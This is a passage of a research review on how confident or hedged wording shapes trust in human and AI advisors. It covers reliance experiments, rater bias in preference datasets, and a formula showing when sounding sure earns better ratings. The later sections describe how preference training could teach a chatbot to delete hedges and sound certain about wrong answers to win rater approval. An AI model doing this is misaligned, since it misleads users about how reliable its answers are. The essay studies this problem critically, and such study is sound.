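The second explanation is that an interval lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points has a reason to reconsider after reading that the total will probably be between 30 and 60. The effect was stronger among people whose guesses fell outside the interval. In the twelfth study, the 95% interval raised their use of the advice from 36.3% to 46.3%. Among people whose guesses fell inside it, use of the advice went from 31.7% to 28.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the COVID-19 study, however, the weight of advice fell significantly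 for guesses inside the interval, from 0.43 to 0.37. That is a sensible response, because the interval implies that those guesses are plausible.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Participants in the twelfth study rated their own predictions as equally accurate with and without an interval, although 70% to 80% of those predictions fell outside the interval.

If the second explanation is right, part of the effect has little to do with how people feel about uncertainty. An advisor who gives a 95% interval that excludes your guess is claiming, quite confidently, that you are wrong. The interval shows some uncertainty, but it also adds information that a best guess alone lacks.

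### Uncertainty about published facts

Sports fans expect uncertainty, but readers of official statistics may not think about it until someone mentions it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) studied such readers in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, participants read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave a figure of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

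Across the four experiments combined, the vague sentence reduced trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range reduced it by 0.15. The sentence also reduced trust in the people behind the numbers by 0.21, but the range hardly affected it. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% either on its own, as "an estimated 3.9%," or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Neither addition significantly changed their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

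The vague sentence reduced trust even though it described the estimate and nobody in the text said "I'm not sure," so leaving self-doubt out of the wording is not always enough to preserve trust. Vague words may reduce trust more than a range does because readers can imagine a large error. The unemployment range put the figure within about 5% of the estimate, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" set no limit, and participants perceived more uncertainty after reading the sentence than after seeing the range. However, the second experiment showed no sign that the disadvantage of words depended on whether the sentence said "slightly," "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

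In the online experiments, very light hedges such as "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but they also didn't make readers see the number as less certain.

Ranges can also reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Gaertig and Simmons's COVID-19 study seems to conflict with this, but its participants saw a best guess as well as the range. The third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that the best guess matters, because a range alone significantly reduced trust in the number, while a range with a central figure did not.

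Averages also obscure differences in how people react to uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a review, describes research in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### How much of the confidence heuristic survives?

Gaertig and Simmons replicated the preference for confident advisors but challenged the further idea that advisors must hide uncertainty to be heard. They also concluded that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, which goes too far.

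Advisors can exaggerate without claiming certainty. Both of Price and Stone's stock advisors gave probabilities, and students still tended to prefer the one whose probabilities were too extreme. In the 2018 studies, participants liked probabilities such as 73% or 85% better than ones near 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. An advisor who believes that the Cubs have a 57% chance might gain little by saying they will win, but could gain by saying 75%. Preferring high probabilities can be sensible when they are calibrated, as they were in the 2018 studies, because they are more informative. But clients who can't check an advisor's record don't know whether the probabilities are calibrated.

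The 2023 studies don't settle this either. Their intervals came from past data, betting odds and published epidemic models, so participants never saw an advisor exaggerate by giving a range that was far too narrow. Participants also chose between the advice and their own prediction, never between two advisors. Someone might follow an advisor who gives an honest range when no other advisor is available, yet hire a rival who claims more precision.

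People also differ in how they react to high confidence. The reflective people who favoured moderate confidence in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* were those who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective participants took high confidence as a sign of expertise. The two groups differed both when they judged a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, but not when the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. Reflective people may therefore be considering how sure anyone could be in that situation, and distrusting advisors who claim more certainty than that.

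The answer is different when the advice concerns a settled fact. A 57% chance of winning may be the best forecast anyone can give for a baseball game. But the date of a treaty is on record, so an advisor who says there is "a 70% chance" that it dates from 1713 is admitting a gap in their own knowledge, even though the number sounds like a fact about the world. Gaertig and Simmons tested forecasts and estimates of strangers' answers, so their results may not apply to questions whose answers the advisor could have looked up.

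### What the distinction predicts for AI answers

These experiments suggest that a vague hedge should lower users' approval of a chatbot more than an informative probability would. Suppose a traveller asks whether 50 minutes is enough time to change planes. "I'm not sure, but you'll probably make it" combines two phrases that participants marked down in the 2018 studies. "You should make it, as about 80% of passengers with that connection do" gives a clear answer and lets the traveller judge how far to rely on it.

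The advantage should be smaller for probabilities near 50% and for factual questions, where a percentage reveals a gap in the chatbot's knowledge. Preference training could also replace vague hedges with inflated percentages if people prefer "80%" to "60%" and can't check either.

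## How do people respond to confident and hedged answers from AI?

If people treat chatbots as they treat human advisors, they will judge an answer by how sure it sounds whenever they can't check it. Experiments testing this measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an answer, whether they trust the advisor, whether they rely on the answer instead of checking it or keeping their own, and whether they decide well, which means relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Raters' choices in preference training probably reflect liking and some trust, but the harm an overconfident chatbot does depends on reliance and decisions.

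### Trust in AI and human advisors

People can trust an AI advisor more than a human one and still act no differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On a 7-point trustworthiness scale, participants rated the chatbot 5.64 and the human advisors 4.35. They also found the chatbot's advice more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But donations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

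One reason may be that the chatbot and the human advisors made similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot averaged £36.70 and the humans £35.90. It's also unclear how much confidence affected the chatbot's ratings, because Maier and colleagues didn't vary it. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors, and it affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

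Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people followed AI advisors more often than human ones on questions with right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, they had participants answer questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an advisor by text chat, and then revise their answers. In the experiment that compared advisors, participants went along with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. Expressed confidence didn't vary, so the result doesn't show whether the AI's tone made people follow its advice.

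### Do users like the most authoritative style?

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of AI advice. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice on each. The most authoritative style, "Oracle", simply stated the key evidence. It was among the styles that improved accuracy most, but it ranked in the middle of participants' preferences. Participants most preferred "Alternative Framing", which surrounded the evidence with context that the researchers intended as a distraction. That style produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

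How much participants liked a style clearly didn't match how well they decided with it, but this is weak evidence that people don't prefer confidence. The styles differed more in content and structure than in expressed confidence, and the favorite also consisted of flat statements of fact. The least favorite used questions to cast doubt on the obvious reading of the evidence, and one participant complained that it made them "second guess". Each style also had its own five claims, which may explain some of the differences.

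Participants became more confident in their own answers whichever style of advice they received, including one that consisted only of probing questions and didn't improve their accuracy.

### How users read hedges, certainty markers and plain statements

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested the effect of wording alone. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person saw half the questions in English.

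The researchers also measured how often models were wrong when they used certainty markers on multiple-choice exam questions. Multiplying this error rate by the reliance rate gives a rough estimate of how often a user would accept a wrong answer that came with a certainty marker. These are the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users relied on answers with certainty markers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
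| Such answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Users would rely on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. Those speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging didn't necessarily make GPT-4o safer. A hedge apparently carries less information where hedging is routine, so users would probably learn to ignore the hedges of a chatbot that hedged every answer.

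The task comes from an earlier trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). In the game's first version, 25 participants saw how an AI called Marvin began its answers to questions about little-known capital cities. They relied nearly 90% of the time both on answers with certainty markers and on plain statements, such as "The answer is...". When Marvin hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

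Users therefore assume an answer is confident if it doesn't mention uncertainty. This is reasonable in ordinary conversation, where people who state an answer imply that they know it. But it means a chatbot can be overconfident without ever saying "I'm certain". When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to models in 2023 without asking them to express confidence, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a certainty marker. Preference training that only removes hedges may leave users almost as trusting as training that adds certainty markers.

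Reliance rates depend on the setting. Participants relied on answers with English certainty markers 66% of the time in the bilingual study and nearly 90% of the time in the Marvin game. In both, looking up an answer took participants no time. Hedges may matter much less in everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed about 369,000 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was only 10% higher when the answer contained uncertain language than when it did not.

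Chat logs miss some of the effect because they don't show whether users looked something up elsewhere or ignored the answer. The researchers also detected hedges with word lists, which would count even a hedge about a minor detail in a long answer. Still, a 10% difference is much smaller than the effect in the Marvin game, where a hedge switched people from relying on an answer to not relying on it.

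The type of hedge matters too. Løhre and Teigen found that leaders lost more credibility by saying "I am uncertain" than "it is uncertain". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a related finding about AI answers by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), people who saw the first-person hedges also got more answers right, although they were less confident in the model's answers and less inclined to follow them. Raters may therefore mark down the wording that protected users best.

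More confident wording isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

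### What users think a model knows

Users might do better if a chatbot's wording reflected the model's own estimate of its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. Each model's internal confidence came from the probabilities it computed for possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

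In one test, the researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of the information in their internal probabilities.

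In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in answers of three lengths. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that gave only the expression of confidence). A long explanation can therefore raise people's confidence as a certainty marker does, which might partly explain why people found the talkative chatbot in the donation experiment so convincing.

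Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only participants' estimates for answers where the two happened to match, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer with low internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on ordinary explanations. This is encouraging because it took only three levels of wording. But no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show how people would learn to respond to one.

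Knowing that a model is unsure may not help people decide better. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. People who know less than the model gain little from knowing it is unsure unless they can look the answer up.

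### Can users learn to correct for an overconfident AI?

Feedback is as important with AI advisors as with human ones. Jones and colleagues gave some participants an AI that always argued for the right answer and others an AI that always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of noticing that the unhelpful AI was always wrong.

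With enough feedback, people can also learn to discount exaggerated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right on each of 50 trials. Participants saw only the AI's stated confidence, and after each judgment they were told whether it had been right. For one group the AI was overconfident, and the best rule was to accept its answer only when its confidence was above 75%. This group's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

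These participants did much better than those in Stanciu and Fiser's betting task, who mostly took an overconfident player's confidence at face value. But the new task was easier in several ways. Participants followed one advisor instead of two and saw its confidence as a number. The AI's confidence was also so informative that someone who knew the best rule for using it could have judged its answers with 97% accuracy. Users can't learn such a rule from a chatbot that gives nearly every answer the same high confidence.

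Overconfidence can also do damage that outlasts it. In the later versions of the Marvin game, participants saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three settings:

- **Calibrated:** certainty markers came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. Participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.
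- **Overconfident:** in the first 20 rounds, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty markers. Participants made the correct choice 76% of the time in these rounds, and 86% in the 30 calibrated rounds that followed.
- **Underconfident:** in the first 20 rounds, Marvin hedged five right answers. Participants scored 66% in these rounds but 98% afterwards.

In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident setting, participants relied on 81% of the answers with certainty markers, though only 66% of those answers were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance. But in the game, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earns nothing. Participants who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them. This would be a mistake if the penalty for wrong answers were large enough.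 If a wrong answer lost four points, for example, relying on confident answers would earn points on average only if more than 80% of them were right.

The incomplete recovery is better evidence of harm. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's certainty markers were reliable again and participants rarely relied on hedged answers, so most of their remaining errors probably came from looking up confident answers that were right. This resembles the witness experiments, in which a confident error badly damaged credibility. But the groups were small, and the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out spammers, which may also have removed some people who were confused.

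### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Developers could also display a model's uncertainty separately from its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting of uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web. The results were as follows, with participants rating confidence in their own answers from 1 to 5:

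| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, much as sports fans in Gaertig and Simmons's study followed advice somewhat more when it came with an interval. Uncertainty scores for the whole answer or for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw scores for each step also checked less for themselves. They clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

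None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. The participants who checked less therefore saved some effort without clearly doing worse. But they relied on the model's own uncertainty scores, which Villavicencio and colleagues note are often overconfident.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores might not help users much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores calibrated users' trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because users couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. Suppose an AI gives ten answers with 70% confidence and seven are right. A user who would be right half the time alone does best to follow all ten, and will still be wrong three times. The score improves decisions only if it leads users to check the answer or use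 better knowledge of their own.

Confidence may also matter less when people have other evidence to judge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), general warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health information lowered people's trust in chatbots but did not make people surer about when to rely on one. Their confidence in that choice averaged 3.85 out of 5 with warnings and 3.97 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

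Overstated confidence can improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This can happen because people often give good advice too little weight. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time ignores any advisor who claims less than 90% confidence. An AI that is right 80% of the time would help this person by claiming 90%. But on any subject where the AI was right less than 60% of the time, the same claim would make the person's decisions worse, and they would have no warning.

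## Do the people who rate AI answers favour confident ones?

In Sah and colleagues' experiments, participants who got no feedback moved almost all the way towards a confident advisor's guess. Raters work in conditions much like theirs. A rater reads two answers, often on an unfamiliar subject, and scores them or picks one, but doesn't act on either and never learns how it would have turned out.

Raters also have little time. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, an early controlled test of how tone affects ratings, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people 30 pence to score a pair of answers for quality. Median pay exceeded £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on each pair. Other raters got 60 pence to look for several kinds of error in a pair, including factual errors, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They typically spent less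 than three minutes on each pair.

The researchers asked the quality raters to imagine they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with each answer. The ratings therefore measure how much raters liked an answer. Raters who care about accuracy will take it into account, but only as far as they can judge it.

The comparison with the advice experiments isn't perfect. Raters see two answers side by side, and if the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They can also look things up for free. But they lose nothing if they are fooled, whereas Sah and colleagues' participants were competing for prizes.

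### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues had people rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

The researchers also included answers written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these down as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Apparently, a bad impression of one quality lowered their ratings of others, and a confident tone might raise ratings of other qualities in the same way.

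To test this, the researchers had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to write assertively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable about the topic. Another was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with it. Others asked for simpler or more complex language. Separate groups of raters scored the answers' quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 themselves.

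Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them and the raters found fewer. The raters reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Raters were also much worse at noticing when an assertive answer misrepresented the prompt.

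The assertive answers were, if anything, less accurate, so the raters can't have been using assertiveness as a reliable sign of accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that a confident tone leads raters to overlook mistakes.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five instructions, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes to fewer than ten answers. The same researchers had proposed the hypothesis. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. A rater with three minutes can check a short answer more thoroughly, so tone may not be the only reason raters did better on them.

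### Do raters give assertive answers higher scores?

Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation between assertiveness and quality scores, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This matters because raters could miss errors in assertive answers without liking those answers any better.

This correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores. A model may write more assertively when it has a good answer, or raters may describe an answer as assertive because it is good. The second possibility is quite likely, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. A complete and correct recipe is more persuasive than a muddled one in any tone, so the correlation could be high even if raters ignored tone.

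Comparing the instructions is more informative because the researchers controlled them. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction, and answers written under the cautious one scored lowest. So sounding unsure seems to have lowered an answer's score more than sounding assertive raised it.

The cautious instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and it could make the remaining answers less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, a model called Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for not giving the recipe, even if they didn't mind the uncertainty.

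Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same level of quality, raters judged the answers of Meta's Llama 2 13B the most assertive and those of Command 52B the least. Llama 2 had been trained with RLHF, while Command had been fine-tuned on preference scores without it. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality. They call this preliminary, and the evidence is weak because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. The comparison does show that a model can score well without being especially assertive.

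### Hedges and certainty markers in training data

If raters favour confident wording, it should turn up more often in the answers they choose. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Marvin trivia game, looked for this in four datasets that had been used to train an open reward model. They searched for hedges and certainty markers in the chosen and rejected texts:

| | Rejected texts | Chosen texts |
|---|---|---|
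| Contained a hedge | 5.02% | 4.47% |
| Contained a certainty marker | 2.95% | 2.72% |

Hedges were more common in rejected texts, as the inheritance hypothesis predicts. Certainty markers such as "I'm 100% certain" were also more common in rejected texts, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than texts with certainty markers and 9% more often than hedged ones. Raters in these datasets apparently leaned towards answers with no mention of certainty, which players of the Marvin game trusted about as much as answers with certainty markers.

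The differences were also small. Since there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, the percentages in the table imply that texts with a hedge were chosen about 47% of the time and texts with a certainty marker 48%, where 50% would mean no preference. Both differences were statistically significant, but someone reading a few hundred of these comparisons would be unlikely to notice them.

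The audit was crude and could have missed a stronger preference. Like Biswas and Lin's word lists, its word patterns also counted hedges about minor details. Longer texts have room for more markers of either kind, so if raters preferred longer texts, that would have hidden part of any penalty for hedging. One of the four datasets is also labelled synthetic, so its preferences may not have come from people. Still, even a small preference in the data can matter if training magnifies it, and the reward model trained on these datasets scored hedges far below plain statements.

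### Newer and larger sets of ratings

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured preferences for 40 traits in three newer datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. In the second, PRISM, people from many countries talked with models, often about values or controversial topics. In the third, MultiPref, experts and non-experts rated the same answers.

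For each pair of answers, an AI model decided which showed more of a trait, or that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then calculated the strength of the preference:

strength = (2 × win rate − 1) × share of pairs where the trait applied

The win rate is how often people chose the answer with more of the trait. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. In 27% of Chatbot Arena pairs, for example, one answer acknowledged limitations or uncertainty more than the other, and people chose that answer about 41% of the time. The strength is (2 × 0.41 − 1) × 0.27, or about −0.05.

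The table gives win rates, which follow from the researchers' agreement figures, with strength in brackets:

| Answer with more of this trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes confident statements | 62% (0.10) | 61% (0.10) | 65% (0.06) |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | 41% (−0.05) | 48% (−0.01) | 53% (0.01) |
| Refuses to answer | 13% (−0.05) | 34% (−0.05) | 59% (0.01) |
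| Is verbose | 58% (0.16) | 64% (0.26) | 68% (0.34) |

People preferred the answer with more confident statements in all three datasets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result on certainty markers, because an answer can sound confident without them by stating things flatly. People clearly penalised answers that acknowledged uncertainty in the Chatbot Arena data, but the penalty was close to zero in the other two datasets.

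I would put limited weight on the confidence figures, though, because it is hard to say which of two answers is more confident.

Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. Where both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. For verbosity, they agreed 89% of the time. AI judges can also disagree. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the labels for the table, judged GPT-5.1-Chat's answers somewhat less confident than GPT-4o's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them much more confident. The answers Gemini labelled more confident also tended to be those it labelled more factually correct, so Findeis and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show what raters were looking for.

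In MultiPref, non-experts favoured verbose answers (0.37) somewhat more strongly than experts did (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples). This may be because people who know less about a subject rely more on how an answer looks, but the difference is small and concerns length, not confidence.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, took a closer look at PRISM. They analyzed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to the same prompt from the same person. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in each feature went with the following change in rating:

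- length: +5.56 points
- relevance to the prompt: +3.69
- lists and headings: +1.93
- caution phrases: +0.05
- refusals and AI disclaimers: −2.14

For comparison, a person's highest and lowest ratings for the same prompt typically differed by 52 points, so none of these features determines the rating alone.

The list of caution phrases consisted mostly of safety wording, such as "consult a", "be careful" and "risk", and didn't include "I'm not sure", so its near-zero result doesn't show that people accept hedging. People can accept a warning about a medicine without accepting doubt about what the medicine does. The refusal list included "I cannot provide" but also "as an AI", a phrase that can introduce a good answer, so the penalty of 2.14 points may partly be for disclaimers.

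Length may also affect how confident people are in an answer. After each conversation in Chen and colleagues' study, participants rated how "factual and informative" their chosen answer was. They gave higher ratings when it was longer than the alternatives, but the density of numbers and names in it made almost no difference. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts, though, and longer answers often are more informative, so their participants may have been partly right. If length does make answers seem more reliable, preference training could make a chatbot more convincing by making it wordier, even if it hedged as often as before.

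### Is the penalty for hedging deserved?

Hedges often appear alongside things that raters have good reason to dislike, most obviously refusals. Of the three datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied, the one where raters most disliked refusals was also the one where they most disliked acknowledgements of uncertainty. In MultiPref, the only dataset where raters usually preferred refusals, they favoured answers that acknowledged uncertainty slightly more than half the time. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that includes harmful requests, where refusing can be the right answer. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what we would expect if much of the apparent dislike of uncertainty were a dislike of unhelpful answers.

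People who rate AI answers sometimes penalise refusals that are justified. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the traits people reward in a dataset without having to guess them beforehand. They found that Chatbot Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

Weaker models could also account for some of the penalty, if they hedge more and give worse answers. Chen and colleagues could partly test this for refusals and disclaimers, because in later turns of the PRISM conversations people compared two answers from the same model. Refusal language still lowered ratings, but by 0.81 points instead of 2.14, and length raised them by 1.84 instead of 5.56. Differences between models therefore can't explain the whole effect. The researchers didn't measure ordinary hedges, so this check doesn't cover them.

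Hedged answers are also more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the answers with certainty markers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind and can't check either. If the two are right or wrong independently, the chances are:

- only the certain answer is right: 0.53 × 0.68 = 36%
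- only the hedged answer is right: 0.47 × 0.32 = 15%

When only one of a certain answer and a hedged answer is right, it is the certain one about 71% of the time, so a rater who knew nothing else should choose it. By that standard, the training data's lean against hedges looks modest. Although the models were badly overconfident, their hedges were still informative, and raters would have been wrong to ignore them.

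A better test would hold the answer fixed and change only the wording. Researchers could show raters true and false claims in equal numbers, each with and without "I'm not sure, but". Raters who valued calibration and could tell which claims were true would prefer the plain version of the true claims and the hedged version of the false ones. Raters who preferred the plain version of both would be rewarding confidence for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues came closest to this test, but their instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone.

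Suppose raters mark down hedged answers only because those answers are more often wrong. Training on these ratings could still teach a model to delete the hedges rather than get more answers right. Deleting hedges is much easier, and raters who can't check the facts would reward it just as much. Hedges would then disappear from the wrong answers, where users need them most.

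## How does a reward model learn to favour confidence, and how does training magnify it?

In the training data that Zhou and colleagues searched, raters had only a slight bias against hedges. Training can magnify even a slight bias enough to change a chatbot a great deal. The numbers below come from simple formulas for the rater, the reward model and the training, and are illustrations, not estimates for any real chatbot.

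### When does sounding sure earn a better rating?

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, and the rater finds out whether it is right with probability v. Compared with a hesitant version of the same answer, a confident version changes the rating as follows:

- The rater finds out that the answer is right: the rating rises by g.
- The rater finds out that the answer is wrong: the rating falls by l.
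- The rater doesn't find out: the rating rises by b.

On average, confidence therefore changes the rating by

v × [p × g − (1 − p) × l] + (1 − v) × b

This is positive, so that confidence pays, when

p > [v × l − (1 − v) × b] / [v × (g + l)]

The credibility ratings from the second weight-guessing study by Sah and colleagues supply rough values: g = 0.14 and l = 0.59 with free feedback, and b = 0.34 without feedback. These values give the following thresholds:

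| Chance that the rater finds out (v) | Confidence pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 40% | 11% |
| Below about 37% | 0%, so it always pays |

If the rater always finds out whether an answer is right, the model has a sensible incentive to sound sure only when its answer is very likely right. If the rater finds out half the time, the model gets a higher reward by sounding sure even about some answers that are probably wrong. If the rater finds out less than about 37% of the time, the model gets a higher reward by sounding sure about everything.

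The thresholds are rough. g was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and if it were zero, the threshold at v = 50% would be 42% instead of 34%. The 37% figure doesn't depend on g, since it equals b / (b + l). A single error might also lower a confident advisor's rating by less than 0.59, because participants rated their advisors after five answers that were all right or all wrong.

Sounding confident can also lower v. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, participants in Sah and colleagues' study bought it for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs if their advisor was confident and 1.58 if the advisor was hesitant. That puts v at about 13% and 32%, low enough for the formula to favour confidence in every case. Confident advisors did have more influence in this group, but their credibility ratings didn't differ reliably from those of hesitant advisors. The formula is therefore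 a better guide to how checking changes the incentive than to the exact ratings people give.

For people who rate chatbots, v is the chance that they notice whether an answer is right, which may be much lower than the chance that they try to. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd raters marked factual errors in assertive answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. If v is near that low, a chatbot would get better ratings by sounding sure of every answer.

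### How choices become scores

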